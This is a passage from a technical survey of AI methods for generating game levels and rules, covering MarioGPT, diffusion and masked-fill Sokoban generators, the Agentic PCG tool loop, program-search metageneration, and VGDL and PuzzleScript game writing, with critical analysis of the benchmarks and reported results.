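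A separate test of prompts used 1,000 other samples. The output matched the request for blocks 92% of the time, for pipes 81%, for elevation 76% and for enemies 68%. Because these were not the 250 levels tested for completability, the results don't show how often a level was both completable and what the user had asked for.

MarioGPT also reproduced its training levels almost exactly at a temperature of 1, so Sudhakaran and colleagues used temperatures of 2.4 to 2.7, at which the levels varied but kept some of their quality.

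### A small text encoder against two large ones

MarioGPT relied on a pretrained encoder to process its prompts. Schrum, Kilday and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Level Diffusion Models With Various Text Encoders for Super Mario Bros*, asked whether that was necessary. Their generator, MarioDiffusion, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a level remains. They cut the levels of the same two games into 7,687 overlapping scenes of 16 by 16 tiles, and a program captioned each one in a fixed style, such as "full floor. one enemy. a few question blocks." They then compared two pretrained encoders, MiniLM and GTE, with a small one trained from scratch on the captions alone.

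Most of the diffusion models scored above 0.9 (on a scale from −1 to 1) for captions of real scenes held back from training. For 100 randomly assembled captions, no model kept an average above 0.5, and the one with the small encoder scored highest. It also trained much faster than the models with GTE. However, the small encoder can't process words that never appeared in the captions, so users of Schrum and colleagues' level editor build captions by ticking boxes.

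These scores give credit for concepts that are neither requested nor present, so they can overstate how well a scene matches its prompt. The program captions the generated scene and compares that caption with the requested one. Each concept earns 1 if it is in both captions or in neither, part of a point if only the quantity differs, and −1 if it is in only one caption. In one example the prompt asked for eight things: a floor with a gap, platforms, enemies, coins, a line of coins, towers, a staircase and question blocks. The scene had an unbroken floor, two enemies, a staircase and two question blocks, but it still scored 0.478 because ten of the 18 concepts were neither requested nor present. The average for the eight requested concepts alone would be −0.175.

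However, some of the random captions described scenes that no Mario designer would make, such as cannons with no floor under them. The high scores on captions from the game are also less impressive than they seem, because the generated scenes usually differed from a real scene by only three to five tiles out of 256. The models had mostly learned to return the scene that went with the caption.

### Filling in a hidden board

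Unlike GPT-2, Baghal's generator, from August 2026, can fill in the squares of a Sokoban level in any order. During training, a program hides a random selection of squares on a Boxoban board, from one square to all 100, and the model learns to predict what was there. If only the middle square of the top corridor in the example above were hidden, the model would have to choose between floor and wall, and it could use the positions of the box, the goal and the player to do so.

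To generate a level, the model starts with every square hidden. It then repeats three steps 100 times:

1. For every hidden square, it assigns a probability to each of the seven tile types, given the squares already visible.
2. The sampler picks one hidden square at random.
3. It draws a tile for that square from the model's probabilities and fixes it for good.

The model has 4.9 million parameters, about a twentieth of MarioGPT's, and Baghal trained it on 450,000 puzzles with one consumer graphics card. Neither training nor generation used a solver. Of 50,000 puzzles it generated, 77.4% were solvable. The model wasn't copying its training puzzles, since a typical generated puzzle differed from its nearest neighbour in the training set by 12 squares, the same as for real puzzles it had never seen.

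Baghal then found that removing a single interior wall made 94.5% of the failed puzzles solvable. The model had given those walls a median probability of 0.45 when it placed them, against 0.93 for the other interior walls in the same puzzles. Counting the repaired puzzles as successes would raise the rate to 98.7%. But that figure would measure the model combined with a solver, since finding the right wall requires testing. Removing a wall also never invalidates an existing solution, because every open route stays open.

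Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised solvability by 3.8 points, but the puzzles had more walls and were easier, with the median one taking the solver 36% less work. A high solvability rate can therefore result from generating easier puzzles.

Baghal argues that filling in squares in any order suits Sokoban better than writing left to right, because squares far apart constrain each other. The comparison with GPT-2, which reached 54% playable levels on nearly the same data, seems to support this, but Baghal's model was trained for 1,000 passes through its puzzles and GPT-2 for the equivalent of about seven. In Baghal's run, the prediction error levelled off early and solvability then rose by roughly 25 points, so GPT-2's training may have stopped too soon.

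### How much pretraining was worth

Sudhakaran and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model predicted 93% of non-empty tiles correctly, compared with 31% for the same network trained from scratch. This large benefit from pretraining appears to contradict Todd and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 performed equally well with and without pretraining.

The most likely explanation is the amount of training. MarioGPT was trained on 200,000 samples from 37 levels, and Todd's models on about 3.2 million samples from 438,000 levels. Sudhakaran and colleagues add that they hardly tuned the from-scratch version, which could probably do better. GPT-3's success with Microban fits the same pattern, though it was only one run. With plenty of Sokoban puzzles, a tiny network with no language pretraining was enough. Pretraining seems to make up for missing game data and to matter less as that data grows.

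A pretrained encoder is useful for interpreting requests when users can phrase them however they like. If users stick to a fixed list of phrases, an encoder limited to those phrases does at least as well.

The pretrained models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, so fine-tuning a current model on 60 rooms might work much better than it did with GPT-3.

### Requests the training data didn't cover

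Baghal's model can only fill 100 squares with seven kinds of tile, so it cannot make a larger board or add ice on which boxes slide. MarioGPT accepts any English prompt, but its training prompts described only pipes, enemies, blocks and elevation. It would still produce a level if asked for one that teaches beginners to jump, but there is no reason to expect that level to be gentle.

Extending such a system requires programming. To add a new concept to MarioDiffusion, someone has to define it in code, caption the scenes again and retrain the model. Retraining takes 12 to 14 hours on a gaming PC for the faster versions. The model can generate scenes of any length, but longer ones often contained gaps too wide to jump.

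Halina and Guzdial's method adapts to other games better than the neural networks do. After some changes to the matching rules, they used it to make levels for a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked* from one example level and a recording of two players. They didn't evaluate these levels thoroughly, and the program can't take requests in words. General-purpose models accept all such requests and can edit levels for the same games through tool calls, but they may not fulfil the requests.

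### Percentages that can't be ranked

The figures of 88.4% for MarioGPT, 77.4% for Baghal's model, 54% for GPT-2 and 37% for *Metavoidal* aren't directly comparable because each measures something different. Only the *Metavoidal* figure includes a novelty requirement. MarioGPT's figure also varies with the test. Schrum and colleagues cut its levels into scenes 16 tiles wide, ran the same search agent on 100 of them, and got 97%, but short scenes contain fewer places to fail.

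Playability checks fail some of the original levels too. When Schrum and colleagues ran the agent on the 7,687 scenes from the real games, it completed only about 93%, partly because cutting up a level sometimes removes a platform that the player needs. A generator that scores 90% on this test is therefore close to the original levels. In Bhaumik and colleagues' *Lode Runner* study, the simulated player can't dig, although digging is central to the game, and only 22.67% of the original levels count as playable.

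The playability figures in Halina and Guzdial's table of Sokoban generators are hard to compare directly. The table lists three earlier methods at 100%, but two of those results come from collections that contained only solvable levels. In one of these, Path of Destruction, 72% of the levels were duplicates. The figures for reward-trained generators, around 86%, come from an earlier study. That study found that 86.6% of levels were playable for the variant that can edit any square, whereas Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues had reported 67.5% for the same variant in 2020.

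## Levels built with tools, checks and generator programs

Anyone can ask a general-purpose model for a level without first collecting training levels, but a level written in one reply often has basic faults. In *Agentic Procedural Content Generation*, an announcement of his group's work, Togelius (2026) complained that language models miscount players and keys, can't check whether a clear path joins two points, and can't playtest what they make.

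Suppose someone asks for a dungeon with one player (@), one key (K), one door (D) and two enemies (E), and gets this:

```
#########
#@..#..K#
#...#...#
#.E.#.E.#
#..@#...D
#########
```

The level has two players, and the middle wall cuts both off from the key and the door. Deleting one @ and one wall square fixes it. A few lines of ordinary code can detect both errors, so researchers have looked for ways to connect models to such code.

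### Rewriting a whole level

Few researchers have measured how often levels written in a single reply fail, and the clearest figures are from 2024. In *Consistent Game Content Creation via Function Calling for Large Language Models*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis had GPT-3.5 build dungeons through five series of requests, such as adding a room connected to the first one or turning a fallen angel into a capybara. In three set-ups, the model had to write out the entire level again after every request, with plain instructions, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. Each series was run ten times in each set-up, and none of these 150 runs got to the end of its series. Typically, GPT-3.5 added a room without the connecting corridor that the prompt asked for.

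Later models read maps better, but the format still mattered. In *Conversational Interactions with Procedural Generators using Large Language Models* (2025), Whitehead, Wessel and colleagues tested several of these models on 642 multiple-choice questions about 31 small town maps. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 66.9% correctly when given a grid of tile numbers and 94.1% when given a list of facts in words, such as a brown house at the top left with one door. The comparison favours the list, because GPT-4o-mini had written the questions from those same facts. The team also built a prototype in which a model edited the tile map directly, but they found the results disappointing and gave no figures.

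The strongest models of 2026 can locate squares on small Sokoban boards almost without error, so the levels they write in a single reply are probably better too. It is hard to say how much better without measuring them.

### Edits that can't break the rules

In Gallotta and colleagues' LLMaker, GPT-3.5 builds a level by adding rooms and enemies through tool calls instead of writing the level out. If a call breaks a rule, for instance by giving an enemy a speed outside the allowed range, the program that carries out the call can reject it and return an explanation.

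GPT-3.5 completed 42 of 50 runs using tool calls. In the other eight, the dungeon was legal but didn't match the request, and seven of those were in the same series. Tool calls were also faster, because the model had to write only the details of one change. On the longest series, a reply took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 26.6 with plain instructions and 67.3 with step-by-step reasoning.

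LLMaker can produce a dungeon that is legal but bad, because it doesn't check whether a player could finish the level or whether the fights are fair. Designers can ask only for changes that a programmer has provided for. Two prototypes by Whitehead and colleagues show how much the choice of functions matters. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash could place single tiles and follow requests such as putting a tree above the mushroom, but it placed about five trees when asked for a forest. In the other, GPT-3.5 could scatter many objects with one call, but it had only four placement functions, and users had to phrase their requests in a fairly fixed way.

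### One cycle of Agentic PCG

*Agentic PCG* (Jiang, Earle and colleagues, March 2026) combines tool calls with a score that a program computes after each round of edits. Its tasks come from the PCG Benchmark, a collection of twelve generation problems by Khalifa and colleagues. The system handles two kinds of maze, dungeons in the style of *Zelda*, Sokoban, *Lode Runner* and short *Super Mario* levels.

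1. A program writes a prompt with the current level as rows of characters, its measured properties, the target for each property, the current score and a list of tools. The prompt can also include what happened to the previous edit.
2. The model replies with its reasons, a plan and a list of tool calls, or with a message that it has finished.
3. The program carries out the calls. The basic tool places a single tile, a line or a rectangle. For mazes, the model can also run older generators, which carve winding corridors, divide the map into rooms or dig a random cave, and tools that smooth the result or connect regions that are cut off.
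4. The program measures the new level and computes its score. In *Super Mario* this means letting an artificial player run through the level while the enemies move.
5. If the score has gone up, the program keeps the new level. Otherwise it normally restores the old one.

The cycle repeats until the model stops, the accepted changes use up a budget, or the run reaches a maximum number of steps.

The score is a weighted sum with four parts. A property with value $x$, target $x^*$ and weight $w$ contributes

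$$-w\,|x-x^*|,$$

or $+wx$ if the designer wants as much of it as possible. The program adds a large bonus if the level is playable and a large penalty if it isn't. In some games it also rewards fixed requirements, such as exactly one player, and penalises deviations from them. Finally, it subtracts points if more than 60% of the tiles differ from the last accepted level.

In one maze run, the longest route was 92 steps and the target was 256. The maze had one connected region, as requested. The difference in route length had a weight of 1 and the difference in number of regions had a weight of 10, so the score in the prompt was $-|92-256|-10\,|1-1|=-164$.

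In one *Super Mario* run, the program rejected an edit because it lowered the level's score. The targets were three enemies killed, three coins collected and five jumps, and the artificial player had managed two, three and four in the current level. The model then changed 102 of the 512 squares with 16 tool calls. The player now killed a third enemy but collected only one coin and jumped only three times. The score fell from 70 to 50, which fits a weight of 10 for each count. The next prompt listed all these changes so the model could take them into account.

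Always rejecting worse levels can leave a search stuck, so the system has two optional ways of accepting some of them. One accepts a worse level with a fixed probability. The other, simulated annealing, accepts it with probability

$$p=e^{\Delta s/T},$$

where $T$ shrinks from step to step, so that bad edits get through less and less often. Jiang and colleagues define $\Delta s$ as the percentage of tiles changed. That number is never negative, and it would make $p$ at least 1, so they presumably mean the change in score.

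### Eight models on the benchmark

The score inside the loop is used only to choose which edits to keep. Jiang and colleagues evaluated the finished levels with the benchmark's three separate measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

Quality is how well a level meets fixed requirements, averaged over 20 attempts. Each requirement scores 1 if the level is within an accepted range, and less the further the level falls outside it. Control is scored the same way, but against new random targets in each of ten attempts. Diversity is measured by comparing pairs of levels, with a different method for each game. For mazes it counts the squares that differ, and for *Super Mario* it compares where the artificial player went.

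| Model | Maze quality | Maze diversity | Maze control | *Lode Runner* quality | *Mario* quality | *Mario* control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
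| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

In *Agentic PCG*, nearly every model produces mazes and *Super Mario* levels of close to perfect quality, including Qwen 3.5 35B, which ran on two consumer graphics cards. Khalifa and colleagues tried three simple search methods on the benchmark, and none found a *Super Mario* level that met every requirement, even after 200 rounds with 100 candidates each. But their levels were 150 columns wide, compared with 32 in *Agentic PCG*, so part of the improvement is due to an easier task.

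The near-perfect maze scores and the low diversity have the same cause. The models had to make the longest route through the maze as long as they could, or close to it, and the easiest way to do that is a zigzag:

```
.......
######.
.......
.######
.......
######.
.......
```

The route takes 30 steps and passes through every empty square. All the large models found this zigzag pattern, and any two zigzags differ in few squares. Claude Opus 4.6 had perfect quality and the lowest diversity, while GPT-4o mini had the lowest quality and the highest diversity. To loosen the task, Jiang and colleagues added a version in which the route had to connect two doors placed randomly on the edge. Diversity rose for five of the eight models and fell for three.

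The *Lode Runner* scores are harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues blame the benchmark for penalising levels that play differently from a set made by humans. However, according to their appendix, quality in this game is the average of four tiers, and a tier counts only if the level has earned full marks in the one before:

- The level has one player and suitable amounts of gold and enemies.
- The player can reach at least 20% of the level.
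- The player can collect all the gold and uses at least 75% of the ladders, ropes and floor supports.
- The kinds of movement in the level resemble those in the original game.

A level that failed only on resemblance would still score at least 0.75, so averages around 0.23 suggest that most levels didn't get full marks for the counts in the first tier. Four models have the same average, 0.2292, which is a quarter of 11/12. A level would get that score if it narrowly missed the counts and so earned nothing in later tiers. The four models most likely missed by the same amount because the targets in their prompts didn't quite match those in the benchmark.

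Control in *Super Mario* was between 0.76 and 0.83. The standard is strict because a full score requires the exact number of kills, jumps and coins. The score also depends on the artificial player. The one used in the table plans ahead and avoids enemies, which makes it hard to force a kill. When Jiang and colleagues let a simpler player that always runs right and jumps try first, control rose to between 0.92 and 0.99.

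Jiang and colleagues didn't test what the same models produce in one reply, so the benefit of the loop is unmeasured. The closest evidence is a pair of runs on a 50-by-50 dungeon. Gemini 3 Flash changed 83% of the squares in a single step, which amounts to writing a whole level, and raised the score from −1172 to 377. Small corrections, including one of 20 squares, then raised it to the maximum of 750, and the whole run took five steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 749 after 100 steps, of which the program accepted eight. These are single runs, but in the faster one the first full draft scored well below the maximum and needed very little repair to reach it.

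### Described wishes against numeric targets

Users can add a free-text request to the numeric targets. Jiang and colleagues show five examples. Asked for an underground cave filled with Goombas (the small walking enemies in *Super Mario*), the model put a roof high in the sky above an ordinary flat level. The roof makes the level look like a cave but has no effect on play. Asked for a level where Mario jumps off a cliff and bounces off a series of falling Goombas, the model produced falling Goombas that only partly supported the chain of bounces. For a cross-section of a two-storey Goomba home, it placed two Goombas on either side of a wall block that served as a table.

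The dungeon examples were better because meeting the request also helped meet the numeric targets. A request for a challenge room produced a winding corridor, which also helped meet the path-length target, followed by an enclosed room full of enemies.

This follows from the acceptance rule, which compares scores based only on the chosen numeric targets and the fixed checks. The program normally rejects an edit that makes a level more like a cave but loses a coin, and accepts one that gains a coin by removing half the cave. The model can therefore follow the description only where doing so does not lower the score. In the *Super Mario* run with the rejected edit, the user had also asked for two raised platforms and a level that requires climbing to the upper one, but the score measured neither.

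A model could instead judge each edit. Jiang and colleagues expect it would be too lenient on the numbers and give free text too much weight, and they leave the balance to future work. They also didn't measure how often free-text requests succeeded.

### Writing the generator instead of the level

Agentic PCG calls a language model repeatedly for every level. Jiang and colleagues point out that querying a top model during play is impractical for most games. In *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) had a language model write a Python program that generates levels without further calls to the model.

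The search starts with a program that does almost nothing. In each of 50 generations, the system picks a parent from all the programs so far, favoring better ones, and the model writes a changed version. A quarter of the time, the model gets two parents and combines them. The new program must run without crashing in at least three of five trials. If it fails, the system gives the model the error message and the model tries to fix the program. After each generation, the model also writes a short note on what it tried and what happened, and later prompts include the lessons from these notes.

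The system then runs the program 30 times and scores the levels with

$$F=\tfrac{1}{3}(V+Q+D).$$

$V$ is the share of levels with a perfect quality score, $Q$ is the average quality and $D$ is the average diversity over all pairs of levels. Suppose 15 of the 30 levels are perfect, the other 15 have a quality of 0.6, and diversity is 0.4. Then $V=0.5$, $Q=0.8$ and $F\approx 0.57$. A program that returned one perfect level 30 times would score higher, with $V=Q=1$, $D=0$ and $F\approx 0.67$. The prompts forbid fixed layouts, which rules out the most extreme case, but a program can still raise its score by making less varied levels if they are more reliable. The formula also has no term for control. If a designer wants fewer enemies, someone has to edit the code or run the search again.

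Siper and colleagues tested whether a search goes better when the model can build its own library of helper functions. Every five generations, starting with the eighth, the model looks through the best quarter of the programs for code that would be useful elsewhere and turns it into helper functions. The system tests these and adds them to the library for later programs to use. The researchers compared searches with and without this step on small versions of Sokoban, *Zelda*, *Lode Runner* and the platform game *Dangerous Dave*. They ran each comparison twice, once with a set of hand-written helper functions available from the start and once without. With ten runs of each combination, this came to 160 runs.

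Final average fitness was higher with the growing library in all eight comparisons. If the library made no difference, the chance of all eight differences going in the same direction would be 2 in 256, or 0.008. The effect was small for *Lode Runner* without the hand-written functions and largest for *Lode Runner* with them. In the other three games with hand-written functions, the difference could have been chance. Siper and colleagues tested the library as a whole, so they can't say which step helped.

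Of the 80 runs with a growing library, 28 included code that corrects the number of each kind of object, 24 included code that ensures there is exactly one player, and 20 included code that searches for the squares a player can reach. These functions address the same faults that Togelius complained about in levels generated in a single reply. The model has to write each check correctly only once, and the program then applies it to every level.

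Siper and colleagues used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. An average run took about 12 million tokens, two and a half hours and $25, so the whole experiment cost around $4,000. $25 is very little for a studio that needs thousands of levels for one game, and the finished program has to produce each level within two seconds.

### When similar levels count as different

The *Dangerous Dave* levels looked more alike with the growing library than without it, even though the fitness score included diversity. Siper and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's diversity measure for the game, which is based only on the route the player takes to solve a level. Swapping the key and the exit may force the player to walk to the far end and back, so the two versions can count as different even though they look nearly the same.

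The shared functions probably made this worse. In *Dangerous Dave*, one of them placed hazards around the solution path to make levels harder, and later programs reused it. In *Lode Runner*, a similar function put an enemy beside a piece of gold. Both are sensible design ideas, but a search that reuses one in every descendant program will produce levels that all share it.

The maze measure in *Agentic PCG*, by contrast, compares squares and ignores routes, so moving a wall by one column changes many squares but changes little about how the maze plays. Diversity scores of 0.95 in *Super Mario* and 0.15 in a maze are therefore not evidence that one generator is more inventive than the other.

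### Setting the parameters of an existing generator

Professional tools often have their own generators, with settings that are hard to understand. In *Zero-Shot 3D Map Generation with LLM Agents*, Lim, Yan and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet choose those settings for TileWorldCreator, an add-on for the game engine Unity. One copy of the model, the actor, proposes a sequence of generation steps with a value for every setting. Another, the critic, compares the plan with the documentation and a worked example, and either approves it or returns a list of errors. The actor revises the plan once, and the tool then builds the map.

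Both copies get the worked example, so the method isn't strictly zero-shot. The critic's check is weaker than the one in *Agentic PCG* because the critic gets the plan but not the map.

Lim and colleagues asked for a mountain with a single peak, three height layers, grass on top and rocks around it. A pair of models succeeded in eight of ten trials and a single model with the same documentation in six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The success criterion was also lenient, since it accepted maps with several connected mountains. Seven of the pair's eight successful maps had only one mountain, compared with three of the single model's six.

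Documentation made a clearer difference. In a separate test on four maps, people could describe what was wrong and let the model try again. Without documentation, a model failed on both 3D maps and completed the two flat ones, though for one of those it wrote scripts that bypassed the generator. With documentation, a single model eventually completed all four, and the actor and critic did so with an average of 1.5 fewer follow-up prompts per map.

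### A library that people check first

Another option is to use the model only before the level is built. In *Constraint Is All You Need* (2025), Xu and Verbrugge had a language model translate a room's description into formal rules, such as that an object must stand by a wall or be visible from another object. An optimisation program then placed the objects. Xu and Verbrugge later extended this method to buildings with several floors in *A Database-Driven Framework for 3D Level Generation with LLMs* (2025).

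GPT-4o first fills three libraries for a horror game set in a hospital: objects such as an operating table, rooms with their usual contents, and items such as keys. Each entry has a size and rules, for example that a kitchen should be next to a cafeteria. People then correct the entries, which Xu and Verbrugge did themselves in this study. Conventional programs then fit rooms together floor by floor, arrange the furniture by trial and error, and place each key in a room that comes before its door in the order of the building. Because the rule about keys is part of the generator, it doesn't depend on the model applying it correctly in each level.

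Some levels still had blocked doorways, so a repair program moves objects out of the way, and a simulated character then walks through every room in Unity. The program moves or removes any object that stops the character. After these repairs, 5,728 of the 6,000 generated levels (95.47%) passed. Repair removed about nine objects per level and took around eleven minutes. The test checked only whether the character could walk through the building, and Xu and Verbrugge didn't examine whether the levels were interesting to play.

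Designers can control pace by setting a few numbers. By changing how far apart the keys should be, Xu and Verbrugge raised the average time the simulated character needed to complete the objectives from 79 seconds to 115. However, designers can't make free-text requests when generating a level, and a new theme needs a new library.

### What developers want to control

*What game developers actually want from procedural level generation tools* (Endrovski, Dormans and Bidarra, 2026) surveyed 120 people in game development. Asked to pick up to two things that mattered most in AI-assisted level design, 73.3% chose creative control over the final output, 38.3% chose consistency with existing assets and style, and 11.7% chose speed. Full automation appealed to 6.7%, while 35.0% preferred rule-based generation without AI. The most common worry about AI was unpredictable results, cited by 48.3%.

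Endrovski and colleagues recruited respondents through a mailing list on procedural generation, online communities and LinkedIn, so the sample wasn't a cross-section of the industry. More respondents were programmers or technical designers (38.3%) than level and game designers combined (28.3%). People who already like building generators may value control over convenience more than others do.

Two-thirds of the respondents also rated real-time feedback as essential or very important. LLMaker comes close, replying in under ten seconds on average. Searching for a generator program takes hours, but the final program then produces each level almost immediately.

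Respondents ranked control over constraints and rules as the most important feature of tools that let users build a generator from connected blocks. In *Agentic PCG*, a user can set a target for any property that the software already measures, but a new property needs new code. Xu and Verbrugge's library is more open, because a designer can read and change a rule about kitchens and cafeterias. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future agents could write new measures when a user asks for them. The model's reply format already has an option for proposing a new tool, but they report no results from it.

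## New game rules written in description languages

Nearly all the generators so far make content for rules that a person had already written. In Sokoban, for example, the player can push a box but not pull it, and the solver that checks the levels has that rule built in. A language model can also propose rules. To test them, researchers often have the model write in a game description language. One interpreter runs every game in the language, so one artificial player can try them all, and nobody has to program a new checker for each game.

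### Rules need levels

The Video Game Description Language, or VGDL, covers simple arcade games. Here is a complete maze game, with notes after the # signs:

```
BasicGame
  SpriteSet
    wall   > Immovable
    avatar > MovingAvatar       # the player's character
    goal   > Immovable
  LevelMapping
    W > wall                    # W in the level file is a wall
    A > avatar
    G > goal
  InteractionSet
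    avatar wall > stepBack      # walls stop the avatar
    goal avatar > killSprite    # on contact, remove the first one named
  TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=goal limit=0 win=True   # no goals left: win
```

When the avatar touches the goal, the goal disappears, the number of goals drops to zero and the player wins. If the second interaction were `avatar goal > killSprite`, the game would still load, but touching the goal would remove the avatar and the player could not win.

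PuzzleScript, which the game designer Stephen Lavelle published in 2013, is a language for puzzle games on a grid. Each rule gives a pattern to look for and a pattern to replace it with. Sokoban needs only one:

`[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]`

The bar separates two neighbouring squares, and > marks an object about to move towards the next square in the pattern. If the player is about to walk into a crate, the crate therefore moves the same way. The engine tries the rule in all four directions. A second rule would let the player pull crates too:

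`[ < Player | Crate ] -> [ < Player | < Crate ]`

This changes which levels work. Here again is the level with the box stuck against the right-hand wall:

```
#######
#--.--#
#-----#
#----$#
#--@--#
#######
```

With the push rule alone, the level has no solution. With both rules, the player can drag the box two squares to the left and then push it up onto the goal, which takes eight moves. In a level where every box is already in the open, the pull rule would mostly make the puzzle easier. A rule's quality depends on the levels it is used in, so a system that invents rules usually has to make levels as well.

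These languages are also a good test of general knowledge because models have seen so little of them. In *PuzzleJAX*, Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) found about 26,000 PuzzleScript files that people had saved or shared publicly since 2013. These came to some 8,000 different games, a tiny amount compared with the Python code available online. Ludii, a language for board games, has just under 1,200 games. *Usando LLMs para Programar Jogos de Tabuleiro e Variações* (2025) attributes the frequent errors in two earlier Ludii systems to the language's complex grammar and the models' unfamiliarity with it. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made more errors as their game descriptions grew longer.

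### Mazes in VGDL

*Game Generation via Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhao and Liu, 2024) presents LLMGG, the system that Hart counted as both a parser and a generator. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small open model Gemma 7B for a maze game with a level, with seven prompts and ten trials of each. The shortest prompt contained only the request. The others added some or all of the following: the letters to use for wall, avatar and goal, a description of VGDL's grammar, a list of permitted commands, and the full rules of another game, *Aliens*.

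A game counted as correct if it passed three checks. It had to be parsable, meaning a VGDL engine could read it. It had to be logical, with all four blocks present, rules for what happens when the avatar meets a wall and when it meets a goal, and a win condition that didn't end the game at the start. The letters in the level also had to match the objects in the rules. The checks didn't test whether a path led from the avatar to the goal.

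| Prompt | GPT-3.5 parsable | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 parsable | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Plus letters and grammar | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Plus commands, with `killSprite` | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Same, plus *Aliens* | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Plus commands, with `removeSprite` | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Same, plus *Aliens* | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Gemma 7B never produced a correct game. The other two models could write readable VGDL once they had a list of commands, but they kept writing `avatar goal > killSprite`, the mistake described above, even when the prompt stated that the object to be removed comes first. When Hu and colleagues pointed out the error, the model acknowledged it but didn't produce a working rule.

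Hu and colleagues suspected that the models were reading the line as an English sentence in which the avatar kills the goal. They added a command to the language, `removeSprite`, which removes the second object instead of the first. With that command and an example, GPT-4 was right ten times out of ten. The models' habit of reading the line as ordinary English had been a bigger obstacle than the grammar. But a maze is one of the most familiar kinds of game, so the result shows little about whether the models can invent new rules.

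*From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2026) reversed the task with newer models. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, had to work out the rules of nine existing VGDL games from short recordings of play. In one version they wrote VGDL directly. In the other they first drafted a cause-and-effect graph and then translated it into VGDL. Four language models compared the results with the true rules and mostly preferred the graph-based version, in 67% to 81% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 52% to 75% for QwQ-32B. The highest figure for each model came from Qwen3-8B as judge, so one of the two was a judgment of its own output.

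None of the study's measures involved running the games, so they don't show whether the reconstructed rules worked. A preliminary test showed how little the models knew about the games in advance. Qwen3-8B matched a recording to the right game about 80% of the time when it had expert descriptions of the nine games, but only about 45% of the time when it had to write the descriptions from the games' names. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

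### ScriptDoctor's loop

Earle, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *ScriptDoctor*, had models write complete PuzzleScript games, including objects, rules, win conditions and levels. The system works as follows:

1. The model gets documentation and some design ideas from a separate brainstorming step. In the few-shot runs, it also gets human-made games, which the program draws at random from a set of 610 until the prompt is full. It then writes a game.
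2. A parser compares the code with a formal grammar of PuzzleScript, repairs what it can and notes the remaining syntax errors.
3. The PuzzleScript engine tries to compile the game and returns any errors and warnings.
4. If the game compiles, a search player tries every level. It uses breadth-first search, which examines all positions reachable in one move, then all those reachable in two, and so on. It stops when it finds a solution or has examined a million positions.
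5. The model gets its old code back with all these messages, including the length of each solution and the number of positions searched, and tries again.

The model has ten attempts in all. The system accepts a game if it compiles and every level has a solution of more than ten moves. The Sokoban level with the open top corridor would fail because it takes exactly ten moves.

Earle and colleagues ran 20 trials with GPT-4o in each of four set-ups. The examples, where present, took up to 30,000 tokens.

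| Examples | Written reasoning | Compiled | Some level solvable | Met the full criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Yes | No | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 55% | 5% |

Even the trials in the first row were not strictly zero-shot, since GPT-4o had documentation and up to ten attempts with feedback. In 14 of 20 trials, it still failed to produce a game that compiled. Human-made examples helped a lot with compilation, as one would expect if GPT-4o had seen little PuzzleScript.

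Examples did not help in the same way with the full criterion. The 5% rate represents one game in 20 trials, and the set-up with reasoning but no examples also produced one. In a separate test of prompt length, every game compiled when the examples filled 30,000 or 70,000 tokens, but none was accepted.

The newer reasoning models did better, but only slightly on the full criterion. With 10,000 tokens of examples, 67% of GPT-4o's games compiled, compared with 87% of o1's and 93% of o3-mini's. Only 7%, 7% and 20%, respectively, met the full criterion. Earle and colleagues report ten games per model, but the percentages fit 15, which would mean one accepted game each for GPT-4o and o1 and three for o3-mini. These numbers are too small to rank the models.

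The search player examined an average of 22,771 positions per game for o1, against 19 for GPT-4o. Almost the whole difference probably comes from one o1 game, so it is weak evidence that o1's games are generally harder. The standard deviation for o1 was 84,485, or 3.7 times the average, which is about what it would be if one game out of 15 accounted for all the searching.

### Solvable for the wrong reasons

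Compiling a game checks its syntax, and solving it shows that it can be won, but neither shows that the rules do what the designer meant. In one of GPT-4o's games, a wizard and a rogue move at the same time. The wizard teleports through walls, but if a wall is right next to him, he destroys it and stays where he is. The search player used this to change the rogue's position relative to the wizard until one last move put both on their targets. Earle and colleagues count this as a broken rule, but the level was solvable and fairly complex. They observed that the most complex games were often complex because of such faults.

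One of o1's games was better. The player pushes and pulls crates onto targets and can slide them one square further when blocked. A crate on a switch opens a gate. The shortest solution takes 34 moves, and Earle and colleagues found the game tricky but sensible. Their search player solved it after examining only about 1,000 positions, so a good puzzle doesn't have to require a large search.

The feedback about short solutions also had limited effect. When the system asked for harder levels, the models often stretched the map by a few rows or scattered some obstacles. These changes may lengthen the solution without making the puzzle harder. The ten-move threshold can also flag good levels as too easy, since many good human-made puzzles have short solutions.

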